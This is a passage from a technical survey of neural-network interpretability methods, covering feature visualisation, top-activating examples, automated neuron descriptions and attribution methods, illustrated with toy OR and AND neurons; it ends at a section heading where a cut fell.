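An optimised image may also excite a neuron through different activations in earlier layers than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They chose ten classes at random and optimised ten images for each class's neuron in the last layer, where each neuron is meant to detect one known class. They then measured, layer by layer, how similar the activations for these images were to those for photographs of the same class.

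The similarity score is the rank correlation between the two sets of activations, rescaled with two baselines. A score of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of a different class do. The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza were.

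Visualisations look unlike photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar images in general score low. They repeated the baselines with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contained none of the classes the network had learned. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these datasets still resembled one another more than visualisations resembled photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore does not explain the result, although visualisations may differ from photographs much more than the datasets differ from one another.

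An OR neuron that fires for a wheel or a window might therefore also fire for a third kind of input, such as a synthetic texture, and the optimiser might find the texture first. The measurement doesn't show that this happened, and it covers only the output neurons of a single network. A visualisation that passed the test could still be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow has nothing to do with the neuron's response. They also show that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

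### Testing people's predictions

A visualisation could still be useful if people who see it make better predictions. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. In one copy they covered the square that reduced the activation most, and in the other the square that reduced it least. Participants had to predict which copy activated the unit more strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

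Before choosing, four of the five groups saw nine reference images for the unit. One group saw optimised images, and another saw the photographs that activated the unit most. A third saw a mixture, and a fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The fifth group saw no references. The analysis included 50 online participants per group, each with 18 main trials, and units from nine layers of the network.

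Participants chose correctly in about 67% of trials with optimised images as references, 66% to 67% with the other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. The difference between having references and having none was statistically significant, but the differences among the four kinds were not. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, without using the references, gave the right answer 63% of the time.

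So the visualisations gave people only a small advantage, no larger than other images did. It is harder to say how much of the remaining error comes from OR-like units, because Zimmermann and colleagues did not sort the units by the function they compute. But their task shares the weakness of removing one feature at a time. If each copy of the photograph hides one of a strict OR neuron's two features, both copies activate it equally, and even a perfect description of the neuron would not help someone choose between them. Participants tended to do better when the two activations were further apart, but the square would change a strict OR neuron's activation only if it covered both features, or the only one in the photograph.

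### Starting from different images

An obvious fix for the problem with the climb from (0.6, 0.1) is to start from several points, but random noise may not provide enough variety. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports that Erhan and colleagues had found that different random starts usually led to the same final image. Nguyen and colleagues started from real images instead.

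One example from Nguyen and colleagues is the output neuron for "grocery store" in a version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It has to fire for shop fronts as well as rows of fruit and vegetables, which look nothing alike. They call each kind of image a facet, and suspected that ordinary activation maximisation builds fragments of several facets in different parts of one picture because the objective doesn't specify which facet to build. Optimisation similarly combines the OR neuron's two inputs when it ends at (1, 1).

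Their method first collects images that the neuron should respond to, such as the roughly 1,300 training images of grocery stores. It records a late layer's activations for each image, reduces them to two dimensions and divides the images into ten clusters. It then averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and starts the optimiser from each blurry average. For the grocery-store neuron, the results included separate pictures of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop seen from its car park. The starting image still influenced the final picture, and the network classified some of the pictures first as "custard apple" or "fig" and only second as "grocery store".

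For the simple OR neuron, starting one run with more wheel and another with more window would recover both alternatives, while the AND neuron would show both features in each run. The mixture F is harder to identify this way. When its wheel is complete, the derivative for the window is e/2 instead of zero, so the window keeps growing slowly. With a step size of 0.1, completing the window takes about 160 more steps if e = 0.1 and about 1,600 if e = 0.01. A researcher who stops early sees a wheel, and one who waits long enough sees a wheel and a window, so the stopping rule can change the neuron's apparent function.

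The method also depends on the images used to create its starting points. If wheels and windows always appear together in the dataset, no cluster will contain wheels alone. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, so producing ten pictures does not show that the neuron has ten facets. Some of the pictures may be variations of the same facet, as Nguyen and colleagues found in the earliest layers, where the facets did not differ noticeably.

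### Rewarding differences between pictures

Olah and colleagues used a simpler method. They optimised several images together and added a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For one neuron, the ordinary visualisation suggested that it detected the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this broader reading, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

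We can score a pair of inputs by adding their two activations and a diversity term, which is half the distance between them in the unit square. For the OR neuron x1 + x2 − x1x2, the best pair is a wheel alone and a window alone. Each has an activation of 1 and they are 1.41 apart, so the total is 2.71, whereas two copies of (1, 1) would score only 2. For the AND neuron, two copies of (1, 1) are the best pair, because any difference between the inputs lowers the activations by more than it raises the diversity term. The diversity term also separates F from G when e is 0.1, since splitting the features between inputs lowers F's activation very little. This does not contradict the proof, because the reader now has more evidence than the single highest and lowest points.

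The same weight on diversity doesn't separate the features for the graded OR, ReLU(x1 + x2). Removing one feature from an input halves its activation, so the best pair is again two copies of (1, 1). A larger weight can separate the features, but a large enough weight also produces varied pictures for the AND neuron, some of which hardly activate it. The pictures therefore have to be shown with their activations. A picture of a wheel alone is evidence for OR only if the neuron responds to it strongly.

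Olah and colleagues also reported that the diversity term can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, because they make the images different. It can also make the images differ in unnatural ways, for example without separating footballs from golf balls. For some neurons, the varied images shared no single theme. One such neuron responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies.

### Complex cells

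Some cells in the visual cortex have an OR-like response. In the 1960s, Hubel and Wiesel found two types of cell in cats. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation at a certain position. A complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever the light and dark bands fall, a property known as phase invariance. In Hubel and Wiesel's model, a complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells that prefer different positions, so a signal from any of them is enough to activate it.

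Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, used this model to show what activation maximisation misses. If the pooled cells vary slightly, as they would in practice, the complex cell responds at more than 80% of its maximum to every position but most strongly to one. Optimisation finds that position and returns one striped patch, as it would for a simple cell. When Cadena and colleagues ran it from six random starts, four ended at the same best patch. Like the e term in F, the slight difference in response gives the cell a unique best input and hides others that are nearly as good.

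Cadena and colleagues solved this with a more careful diversity term, which rewards a larger distance between the two closest images in the batch. Rewarding the average distance would work poorly, because the average would still be high if half the images had their stripes in one position and half in the opposite position. They raised the weight on diversity as far as they could while keeping the average activation above a threshold, which was 80% of the maximum for the model complex cell and 90% for units in trained networks. For the model complex cell, the method returned patches with stripes spread evenly over all positions.

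The method also revealed hidden variety in the image classifier VGG-19. Among the 256 units of one layer, the smallest distance between images grew at least twofold, and up to a hundredfold for some units, while activation fell by no more than 10%. Units in the same network with random weights were much less flexible, so the flexibility came from training. Some VGG-19 units responded to a texture in any position, while others required a shape in a particular place but tolerated small deformations. ResNet-50, trained on the same task, had hardly any of these texture units in its early layers.

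A threshold of 90% would keep the single-feature images of a strict OR, since a wheel alone activates it fully, and those of F with e = 0.1, since a wheel alone gives 95%. It would exclude those of a graded OR, which reach only 50%, so the batch would look like that of an AND neuron. A wheel and a window may also be harder to find than two positions of a stripe, because a stripe can slide from one position to another while the complex cell keeps responding, but the images between a wheel and a window may not excite the neuron at all.

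A batch of varied images can show that certain inputs are sufficient to excite a neuron, but it cannot rule out a third feature that would also be sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share the same five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently close to them.

### Matching real images instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those of reference images, instead of maximising the neuron's activation. The reference images are usually 50 photographs or parts of photographs that strongly activate the neuron. For neurons inside the network, the method gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen neuron, so that a background such as grass does not enter the picture merely because it often appears with an animal the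 neuron responds to.

This discourages optimised images from endlessly repeating one exciting pattern, a common fault, because such repetition is rare in photographs. VITAL was tested with 42 participants and nine neurons from inside ResNet-50, in an experiment modelled on that of Zimmermann and colleagues. Participants chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL's pictures, and 89% and 87% of the time with pictures from two methods based on maximisation. Nine neurons are a small sample, and the task was probably easier than in the earlier experiment, because all these scores are far above the 67% recorded there.

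VITAL can also separate alternatives if the researcher first divides the reference images into clusters. For one channel of ResNet-50, an ordinary visualisation mixed two unrelated things, while VITAL produced separate pictures of a burrito and a dog's body. For a second channel, it produced a mattress and a racing car. It would likewise produce two pictures for an OR neuron that responds to wheels or windows, as long as the reference images included some with only a wheel and some with only a window.

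Görgün and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the references by adding images from other classes to the 50 correct ones. Another model, CLIP, then classified the synthetic images. Its accuracy fell from 67% with clean references to 47% with 20 wrong images added. ResNet-50 itself still recognised more than 99% of the same images, so its response showed little effect of the contamination. VITAL therefore gives a clearer picture of its references, but finding out whether a neuron needs both features may require images that the references don't include.

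## What do the strongest real examples show?

Top-activating examples avoid one weakness of optimised images because each is an input the network could really receive. A researcher ranks the dataset by how strongly each item activates the neuron and keeps the top few, then a person or a language model names what they share. This works if the top items resemble the other inputs that activate the neuron. For an OR neuron, however, the top items may all be rare cases in which the features it detects happen to occur together.

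### A ranking of a million images

Suppose a dataset has a million images. A wheel appears in 1% of them and a window in 1%, independently. The neuron computes the graded OR, ReLU(x1 + x2).

| Image contains | Number of images | Activation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and window | 100 | 2 | 1 to 100 |
| Only one of them | 19,800 | 1 | 101 to 19,900 |
| Neither | 980,100 | 0 | below 19,900 |

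The OR neuron's top 20 images all show both a wheel and a window, although 99.5% of the images that activate it contain only one of the two. The AND neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) fires only for the 100 images that contain both, so its top 20 could be the same images.

More data makes this worse. Among 10,000 images, only about one would contain both a wheel and a window, so 19 of the top 20 would show just one of them and the OR would be easy to see. Among a million images, about 100 would contain both, which is more than enough to fill the top 20.

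If the window excites the neuron a little less, so that the activation is ReLU(x1 + 0.8x2), the 100 images with both features still come first, at 1.8. The 9,900 images with only a wheel come next, at 1, followed by the 9,900 with only a window, at 0.8. A researcher would have to go past rank 10,000 to find a window without a wheel. Someone who looked at the top 1,000 would find a wheel in every image and a window in a tenth of them, and would probably call the neuron a wheel detector.

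Random variation in the activations does little to bring windows into the top examples. Suppose wheels and windows never appear together, each occurs in 10,000 images, and their activations vary around 1 and 0.8 respectively, with a standard deviation of 0.1, half the gap between them. The two groups then overlap a good deal, but the modest difference in strength has a much larger effect at the top of the ranking, where the chance that even one of the top 20 images shows a window is below 1%.

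A strict OR gives all 19,900 images the same activation, so noise or file order determines which rank highest. If the noise is unrelated to the features, the top 20 are a random sample of those images. About ten will show a wheel, about ten will show a window, and usually none will show both, so the method gives the right answer in this case.

If the neuron's ceiling is only approximate, the top examples can show only images with both features. The sigmoid neuron σ(10x1 + 10x2 − 5) responds very slightly more to two features than to one. A ranking uses only the order, so all 100 images with both features come first unless noise exceeds this difference. A rare alternative can also be missing from the top examples by chance. If windows occur in only 0.01% of images, about 100 of the 10,099 images that excite a strict OR contain one, and a random 20 of those 10,099 will include no window about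 82% of the time.

### How much of a neuron's effect lies at the top

A neuron's responses to images below its top examples would matter less if the network hardly used them. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much ResNet-50 uses them. They set each neuron to 0 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They expressed each change as a share of the model's total, averaged the two, and added up the sizes of these effects, whether the neuron had helped or harmed.

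| Images that activate the neuron most | Average share of its total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Two earlier automatic methods, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, described neurons from their top 15 and top 100 images, respectively. Each of the top 15 images has nearly nine times the effect of an average image, so strong activations matter more, but there are very few of them. The effect is also more concentrated in the top images in deeper layers. The top 10% of images account for 12% of the effect in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers. The measure may understate the importance of the top images because it adds up thousands of tiny changes, some of which may have little to do with what the neuron detects.

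Neuron 136 in that last group looks much like the example with unequal weights. Images of snow and skiing activate it most strongly, and images of dogs activate it less. Descriptions based on the top images mentioned only the snow.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to the neuron's activations over their whole range. They tested these descriptions on 10,000 images not used in the fitting. Predicted and actual activations had an average correlation of 0.38 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for the best of three earlier methods.

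A weighted sum describes a graded OR exactly, but it can fail to separate a strict OR from an AND if the features are common. Suppose the wheel and the window each appear in half the images, independently. For both functions, the best weights are then 0.5 for each feature, and the correlation is 0.82. The two fits differ only in the added constant, which doesn't affect the correlation. If each feature appears in only 1% of images, the sum fits the strict OR almost perfectly and has a correlation of only 0.14 with the AND.

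### The same neuron in another dataset

The top examples also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this with Google's language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 of the final layer activated most strongly on those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, its top examples described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

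To find out how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four text collections through the model. They listed the ten most activating sentences for 25 random neurons and for 33 random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the layer's neurons), and added 29 sets of ten random sentences for comparison. Two people judged each list without knowing whether it was a top-ten list or a random set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron lists, 82% of the direction lists and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

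An OR neuron would behave like this too. Its top examples might all show wheels in photographs of traffic and windows in photographs of houses. But random directions produced patterns just as often, so a change of meaning between datasets is poor evidence that a neuron computes OR. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to BERT's geometry. The four datasets occupy separate regions of the model's internal space and similar sentences lie close together, so the furthest sentences in almost any direction will resemble one another. The annotators' readiness to see patterns also contributed, since some found them far more often than others.

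They also describe the opposite failure. If a direction mixes ten concepts and each sentence contains only one, the top ten sentences may each show a different concept. A reader would then see no pattern and might dismiss the direction, even though it has ten clear triggers.

Automated evaluation may not remove the problem. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), several automated scores were nearly the same for learned directions as for frozen random ones.

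### Written descriptions of neurons

Researchers kept this procedure when they began using language models to describe neurons. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. They took a score of 0.8 to mean that an explanation accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than accounting for its behaviour overall.

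To illustrate what can go wrong, the research group EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", which is an OR inside an AND. The description "stop" is too broad because it includes other uses of the word. "Stop after don't" is right wherever it applies, but it is too narrow because it misses every "won't stop". Top examples that happened to contain only "don't" would lead to the narrow description.

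Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the method and applied it to all 458,752 neurons in one set of layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for about 5 cents each. For each neuron, a language model used 10 to 20 of the top excerpts to write 25 candidate descriptions. The method kept the candidate whose predicted activations correlated best with the real ones. On 100 neurons, the chosen descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's.

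Choi and colleagues state that their descriptions do not represent a neuron's full behaviour. They sometimes saw model behaviour that depended on activations below the top ones, and they found "bible" neurons active on text unrelated to the Bible. Someone using the descriptions would see the same thing if a neuron computed an OR and its description left out one of the alternatives, although other kinds of error would look like this too.

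### Would the scores expose the mistake?

Choi and colleagues scored the candidate descriptions on the 20 most activating excerpts from held-out text, plus five random ones. We can apply a simplified version to the graded OR neuron and its million images, where each image has a single activation. The wrong description is "wheel and window" and the right one is "wheel or window". Each description predicts 1 for images that fit it and 0 for the rest.

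The table also includes F1, which combines the share of images matching the description that activate the neuron with the share of activating images that match the description. F1 is high only when both shares are high.

| Score | "Wheel and window" | "Wheel or window" |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all million images | 0.14 | 0.997 |
| Correlation over the top 20 and 5 random images, if none of the 5 has a feature | 1 | 1 |
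| The same, if one of the 5 has a single feature | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Share of the top 20 that fit the description | 1 | 1 |
| Mean activation of images that fit, minus the mean of the rest | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| F1, if any activation above 0 counts as active | 0.01 | 1 |
| F1, if only activations above 1.5 count as active | 1 | 0.01 |

Correlation over the whole dataset reveals the mistake. With only the top 20 images and five random ones, the two descriptions tie in about 90% of draws, because none of the five contains a wheel or a window. If one of the five contains just one of these features, the wrong description scores slightly higher, because it matches the jump from 1 to 2, which a yes-or-no "wheel or window" leaves out. Choosing the best of 25 candidate descriptions by this score would therefore not reliably pick the right one, even if it was among them.

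The last two rows differ only in the threshold. Raising it above 1 makes the graded OR count as an AND in the test, so even a sound scoring method can give the wrong description a high score.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores that measure how well a description fits a neuron. They took correct labels and either removed half at random, which makes a description too narrow, or doubled their number by adding random wrong ones, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. Correlation, cosine similarity, F1 and two related measures passed. When they computed correlation on 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones, it fell for 88% of neurons with labels removed but only 60% with labels added. On neurons whose function they knew, ordinary correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 at separating right from wrong descriptions, while the version that favours top examples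 scored 0.66.

The 88% comes from a test for descriptions that are too narrow, as "wheel and window" is, but a score can pass that test and still miss this error. The test removes labels at random, so it affects the top examples as much as the others. When someone describes an OR as an AND, all the missing labels belong to images below the top, which this kind of sampling rarely includes.

### Looking further down the ranking

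The most direct fix is to sample weaker activations as well. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how EleutherAI's Delphi software, from 2024, does this for features that a sparse autoencoder, a second network, extracts from a model's activations. Delphi's developers found that top examples alone gave narrow descriptions and uniform sampling gave overly broad ones, so they took examples evenly from all levels of activation. They score descriptions by asking a language model which texts activate the feature, again using activating texts from different levels. For the graded OR neuron, almost every activating image in such a test would contain only one feature, so the description "wheel and window" would fail badly.

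Other methods sample only part of the way down the activation range. A baseline in *Circuit Insights* (2025) takes the 1,000 strongest activations and samples 15 inputs evenly from them. If the features had equal weights, 900 of those 1,000 inputs would contain a single feature, and the OR would be visible. But all 900 would contain only a wheel if the window's weight were 0.8.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning and has a language model describe each cluster separately. One GPT-2 XL neuron that had seemed to have a single meaning received several descriptions, including quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. Separate descriptions work well for an OR if the sample contains the alternatives. In the example with unequal weights, the top 1% is the first 10,000 images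 and the first window without a wheel is at rank 10,001, so the sample would contain none of them.

The evidence that PRISM's descriptions are better is weaker than its best score suggests. In its test, a language model writes text to fit each description, and the score measures whether the neuron responds more to that text than to ordinary text. For GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, and the older descriptions by Bills and colleagues scored 0.64. But the average over the five was only 0.65, and the best of five descriptions taken at random from other neurons also scored 0.65. The test would also not catch an AND description of an OR neuron, because text with both features excites the neuron.

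Images give the same result. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) clusters a neuron's top 20 images, names a concept for each cluster and generates new images to check that they activate the neuron. For the graded OR, all 20 images would show both a wheel and a window, and so would the generated images. The wrong description would pass the check because the generated images would activate the neuron.

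*NeuronScope*, from January 2026, clusters descriptions instead of examples. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of the most activating excerpts. The system then splits these into single conditions, groups similar conditions and rewrites one representative of each group up to five times, keeping the versions that best predict the activations. Neurons had about five groups of meanings on average in the tested layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and three in two smaller models. Rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 over the same system without it, but this gain is weak evidence that the split into several meanings was right.

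The splitting step may even hide the difference between OR and AND. It could split "this neuron activates on images with a wheel and a window" into one sentence about wheels and one about windows, whichever function the neuron computes, and the resulting list wouldn't show how its entries combine. For one Llama neuron, NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the town name "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution or event, and the names of any populated places worldwide. Joined by OR, these amount to "any populated place", and the first two only hint at which names activate the neuron most.

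Logical formulas avoid this ambiguity. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a method that divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and finds a separate formula for each. For the graded OR, it could give "wheel AND window" for the highest range and "wheel OR window" for a lower one. Oikarinen and Weng object that the resulting explanations, with about 15 concepts per neuron, are hard to understand.

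Despite these alternatives, short lists of top examples are still common. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes each feature from at most five top samples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the ten highest-activating sentences, and its score includes ten random sentences that do not activate the feature. For an OR neuron, such sentences contain neither of its two inputs, so an AND description classifies all of them correctly.

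The instructions in *AnyBottle* (2026) explicitly allow for a neuron that responds to more than one concept. A language model starts from the neuron's four top images, can run experiments for up to 25 rounds, and must join the concepts with "OR" if it finds more than one. For the graded OR neuron, all four images would show both a wheel and a window, so getting the right answer would depend on whether the model tested a wheel without a window.

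## Do attribution methods built to repair the gradient recover the OR?

An attribution method that satisfies completeness divides the whole change in activation from the baseline among the features. When the baseline is (0, 0), with neither a wheel nor a window, and the image is (1, 1), with both, the best-known methods of this kind give each feature of a strict OR neuron one half, where the gradient gives zero. They give the features of an AND neuron the same scores, so a reader can tell from the scores which features matter but not how the neuron combines them.

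### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient over all the inputs on a straight line from the baseline to the image. If x′ is the baseline and x the image, the score of feature i is

IGi = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through the points (α, α). For OR = x1 + x2 − x1x2, the derivative with respect to the wheel is 1 − α, which averages 1/2 along the line. The window gets the same score. For AND = x1x2, the derivative is α, which also averages 1/2. For the average of the two features, (x1 + x2)/2, the derivative is 1/2 at every point.

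In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 50 points were more than enough to come within 5% of it. With 50 evenly spaced points, their formula gives each feature 0.49 for OR and 0.51 for AND.

Before averaging, the derivatives do differ. Along the line, the wheel's derivative falls from 1 to 0 for OR and rises from 0 to 1 for AND. But the shape of the gradient along the line doesn't reliably identify the function, because it also depends on how the neuron responds to faint features. For example, the function 1 − (1 − x1⁴)(1 − x2⁴) is a strict OR at the four corners, yet its gradient peaks late on the line, at α = 0.81, much as an AND's would.

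Integrated gradients do not always remove the zero score either. One example is max(x1, x2), another strict OR, with a full wheel and a slightly faint window, (1, 0.9). The wheel has the larger value everywhere on the line, so it scores 1 and the window scores 0, although the window alone would raise the activation to 0.9.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) needs no intermediate inputs. Its Rescale rule replaces the derivative of each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output from the baseline divided by the change in its summed input.

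In the two-layer network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 when both features are present, and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in the sum is −1 divided by −2, or 0.5. Each feature lowers the sum by 1, so the method attributes to it a 0.5 drop in the ReLU's output and a 0.5 rise in the final activation.

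Shrikumar and colleagues also describe a case in which the Rescale rule misleads. For min(x1, x2), which is an AND, the rule gives all the credit to the fainter feature, so at (1, 0.9) the window would get 0.9 and the wheel nothing. They added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each feature 0.45.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Integrated gradients always gives such networks the same scores, because it uses only the derivatives of the function as a whole. This is an advantage for someone asking what a neuron computes, since different wirings of the same OR should get the same description.

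### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised his value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Applied to a neuron, it adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the activation on arrival. If v(S) is the activation when only the features in the set S are present, and there are n features, the score of feature i is

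φi = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features.

Two features can be added in only two orders. For OR, the wheel contributes 1 if added first and 0 if added second, so its score is 1/2. For AND, it contributes 0 if added first and 1 if added second, so its score is also 1/2. For the average of the two features, it contributes 1/2 in either order. Shapley values handle the maximum better than integrated gradients do. At (1, 0.9), they give the wheel 0.55 and the window 0.45.

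Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed this remedy in 2010 for their example of "1 OR 1". It takes a lot of computation, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of orders or subsets.

### Why the halves cannot differ

Any method that satisfies both completeness and symmetry must give this result. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features if swapping them leaves the function unchanged and they have equal values in both the image and the baseline. OR, AND and the average are all symmetric, so in each case the two features get equal scores. All three functions also go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1. Each feature therefore gets a score of 1/2 under all three functions.

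With more features, more functions produce the same scores. When ten features are present, each gets a score of 0.1 if the neuron fires when at least k of them are present, whether k is 1 (an OR), 10 (an AND) or anything between.

Attributions for another image, or from another baseline, do separate the three functions. Each pair in this table gives the wheel's score first.

| Function | Both features, from (0, 0) | Wheel only, from (0, 0) | Both features, from (1, 0) |
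|---|---|---|---|
| OR | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| AND | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Average | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) |

In the middle column, only the wheel differs from the baseline, so by completeness its score is the whole change in activation, which is the neuron's activation for a wheel alone. A researcher who has that image can read the activation directly, so the attribution method adds nothing.

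Many programs use the average over a dataset as the baseline, which can also give the three functions different scores. If the four possible inputs are equally common, the mean activation is 0.75 for OR, 0.25 for AND and 0.5 for the average. Each feature's score at (1, 1) is then 0.125 for OR, 0.375 for AND and 0.25 for the average. These scores differ only because the mean activations differ, so they depend on the dataset. If half the images contain both features and the other half contain neither, the mean is 0.5 for all three functions, and every score is 0.25.

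### Scoring the pair

What distinguishes the functions is the interaction of the two features:

interaction = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The formula gives −1 for OR and +1 for AND, as found earlier, and 0 for the average. A negative interaction means that the features partly replace each other, and a positive one means that each has more effect when the other is present. The sigmoid version of OR has an interaction of −0.98. The graded OR, ReLU(x1 + x2), has an interaction of 0, like the average, because it only adds its features.

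Sarpong and Commey describe two attribution methods that score pairs of features as well as single features. One, the Shapley–Taylor index, extends Shapley values to groups of features, here pairs. For OR, it scores the wheel 1, the window 1 and the pair −1, which are the coefficients of x1 + x2 − x1x2. For AND, the scores are 0, 0 and 1. These scores satisfy completeness, and they distinguish OR from AND at the single input (1, 1) because the method also runs the neuron on the other three inputs.

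The second method, integrated Hessians, instead averages second derivatives, which measure how the wheel's derivative changes as the window grows. The function must have second derivatives everywhere along the path. In a ReLU network these are zero except at the kinks, so the unit min(1, x1 + x2) would appear to have no interaction between its inputs unless the researcher first replaced it with a smooth approximation.

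A pair score also depends on what "absent" means. To compute v for a wheel alone, a program can delete the window or average over the real images that contain a wheel. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two methods give different results when features are correlated. Suppose that half the images have both features and the rest have neither. Every real image with a wheel then also has a window, so averaging gives v = 1 for a wheel alone, for OR and AND alike. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for both neurons, and the AND neuron's features seem interchangeable.

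### Splitting an output into ANDs and ORs

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has gone further and rewritten network outputs as sums of explicit AND and OR terms. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, divide an input into about ten parts and hide them in every combination. They then fit

h = Σ I_and(S) × [all parts in S are visible] + Σ I_or(S) × [at least one part in S is visible]

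Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and each I is a weight. Many sets of weights reproduce every output to within a small tolerance, so the method uses the set with the smallest sum of absolute values.

This works well on the two-feature examples. Apart from the tolerance, a strict OR comes out as a single OR term with weight 1. Without that term, it takes three weights, 1, 1 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 3. AND likewise comes out as a single AND term.

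The graded OR, however, has the same values at the four corners as x1 + x2, and also the same values as the sum of one OR term and one AND term. Each sum has two weights of 1, for a total size of 2, so the criterion does not distinguish a neuron that adds two independent features from one that contains an OR and an AND.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes. With ten parts, there are 2,048 possible weights, of which an average of 10 to 79 were large enough to matter, depending on the model. The 100 largest reproduced the output for all 1,024 combinations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports a similar number of large weights across 100 inputs, typically no more than about 50 per input.

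The fitting procedure rewards having few terms, so a good fit with few terms does not prove that the network works this way. It is stronger evidence that the same terms recur across pictures and networks. In a network that recognised glasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 common terms covered 83% of the important ones in a given picture. When the group trained a second network on different images, simple terms recurred more often than complex ones. Terms found in both networks accounted for more than 70% of the effect of single-part terms, but only about a third of the effect of six-part terms.

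The main cautions come from the same line of research. Zhang and colleagues say that AND and OR terms are not the only way to represent what a network does, and that such a representation is not fully equivalent to the network's true function. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) warns that slight noise in the output can greatly change the extracted interactions, especially those among many parts. Calculating an interaction among ten features requires adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so errors of 0.001 in each could add up to about 1.

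Which terms count as ORs is also partly a matter of choice. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with its sign reversed when the visible and hidden parts swap roles. The gradients of OR and AND are related in the same way.

In all these tests, the output being explained is a network's final score for a class or a next word. One could also apply the formula to a single neuron's activation, but Zhang and colleagues present their terms as properties of the whole network and contrast them with studies of individual neurons.

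### Twelve methods on known formulas

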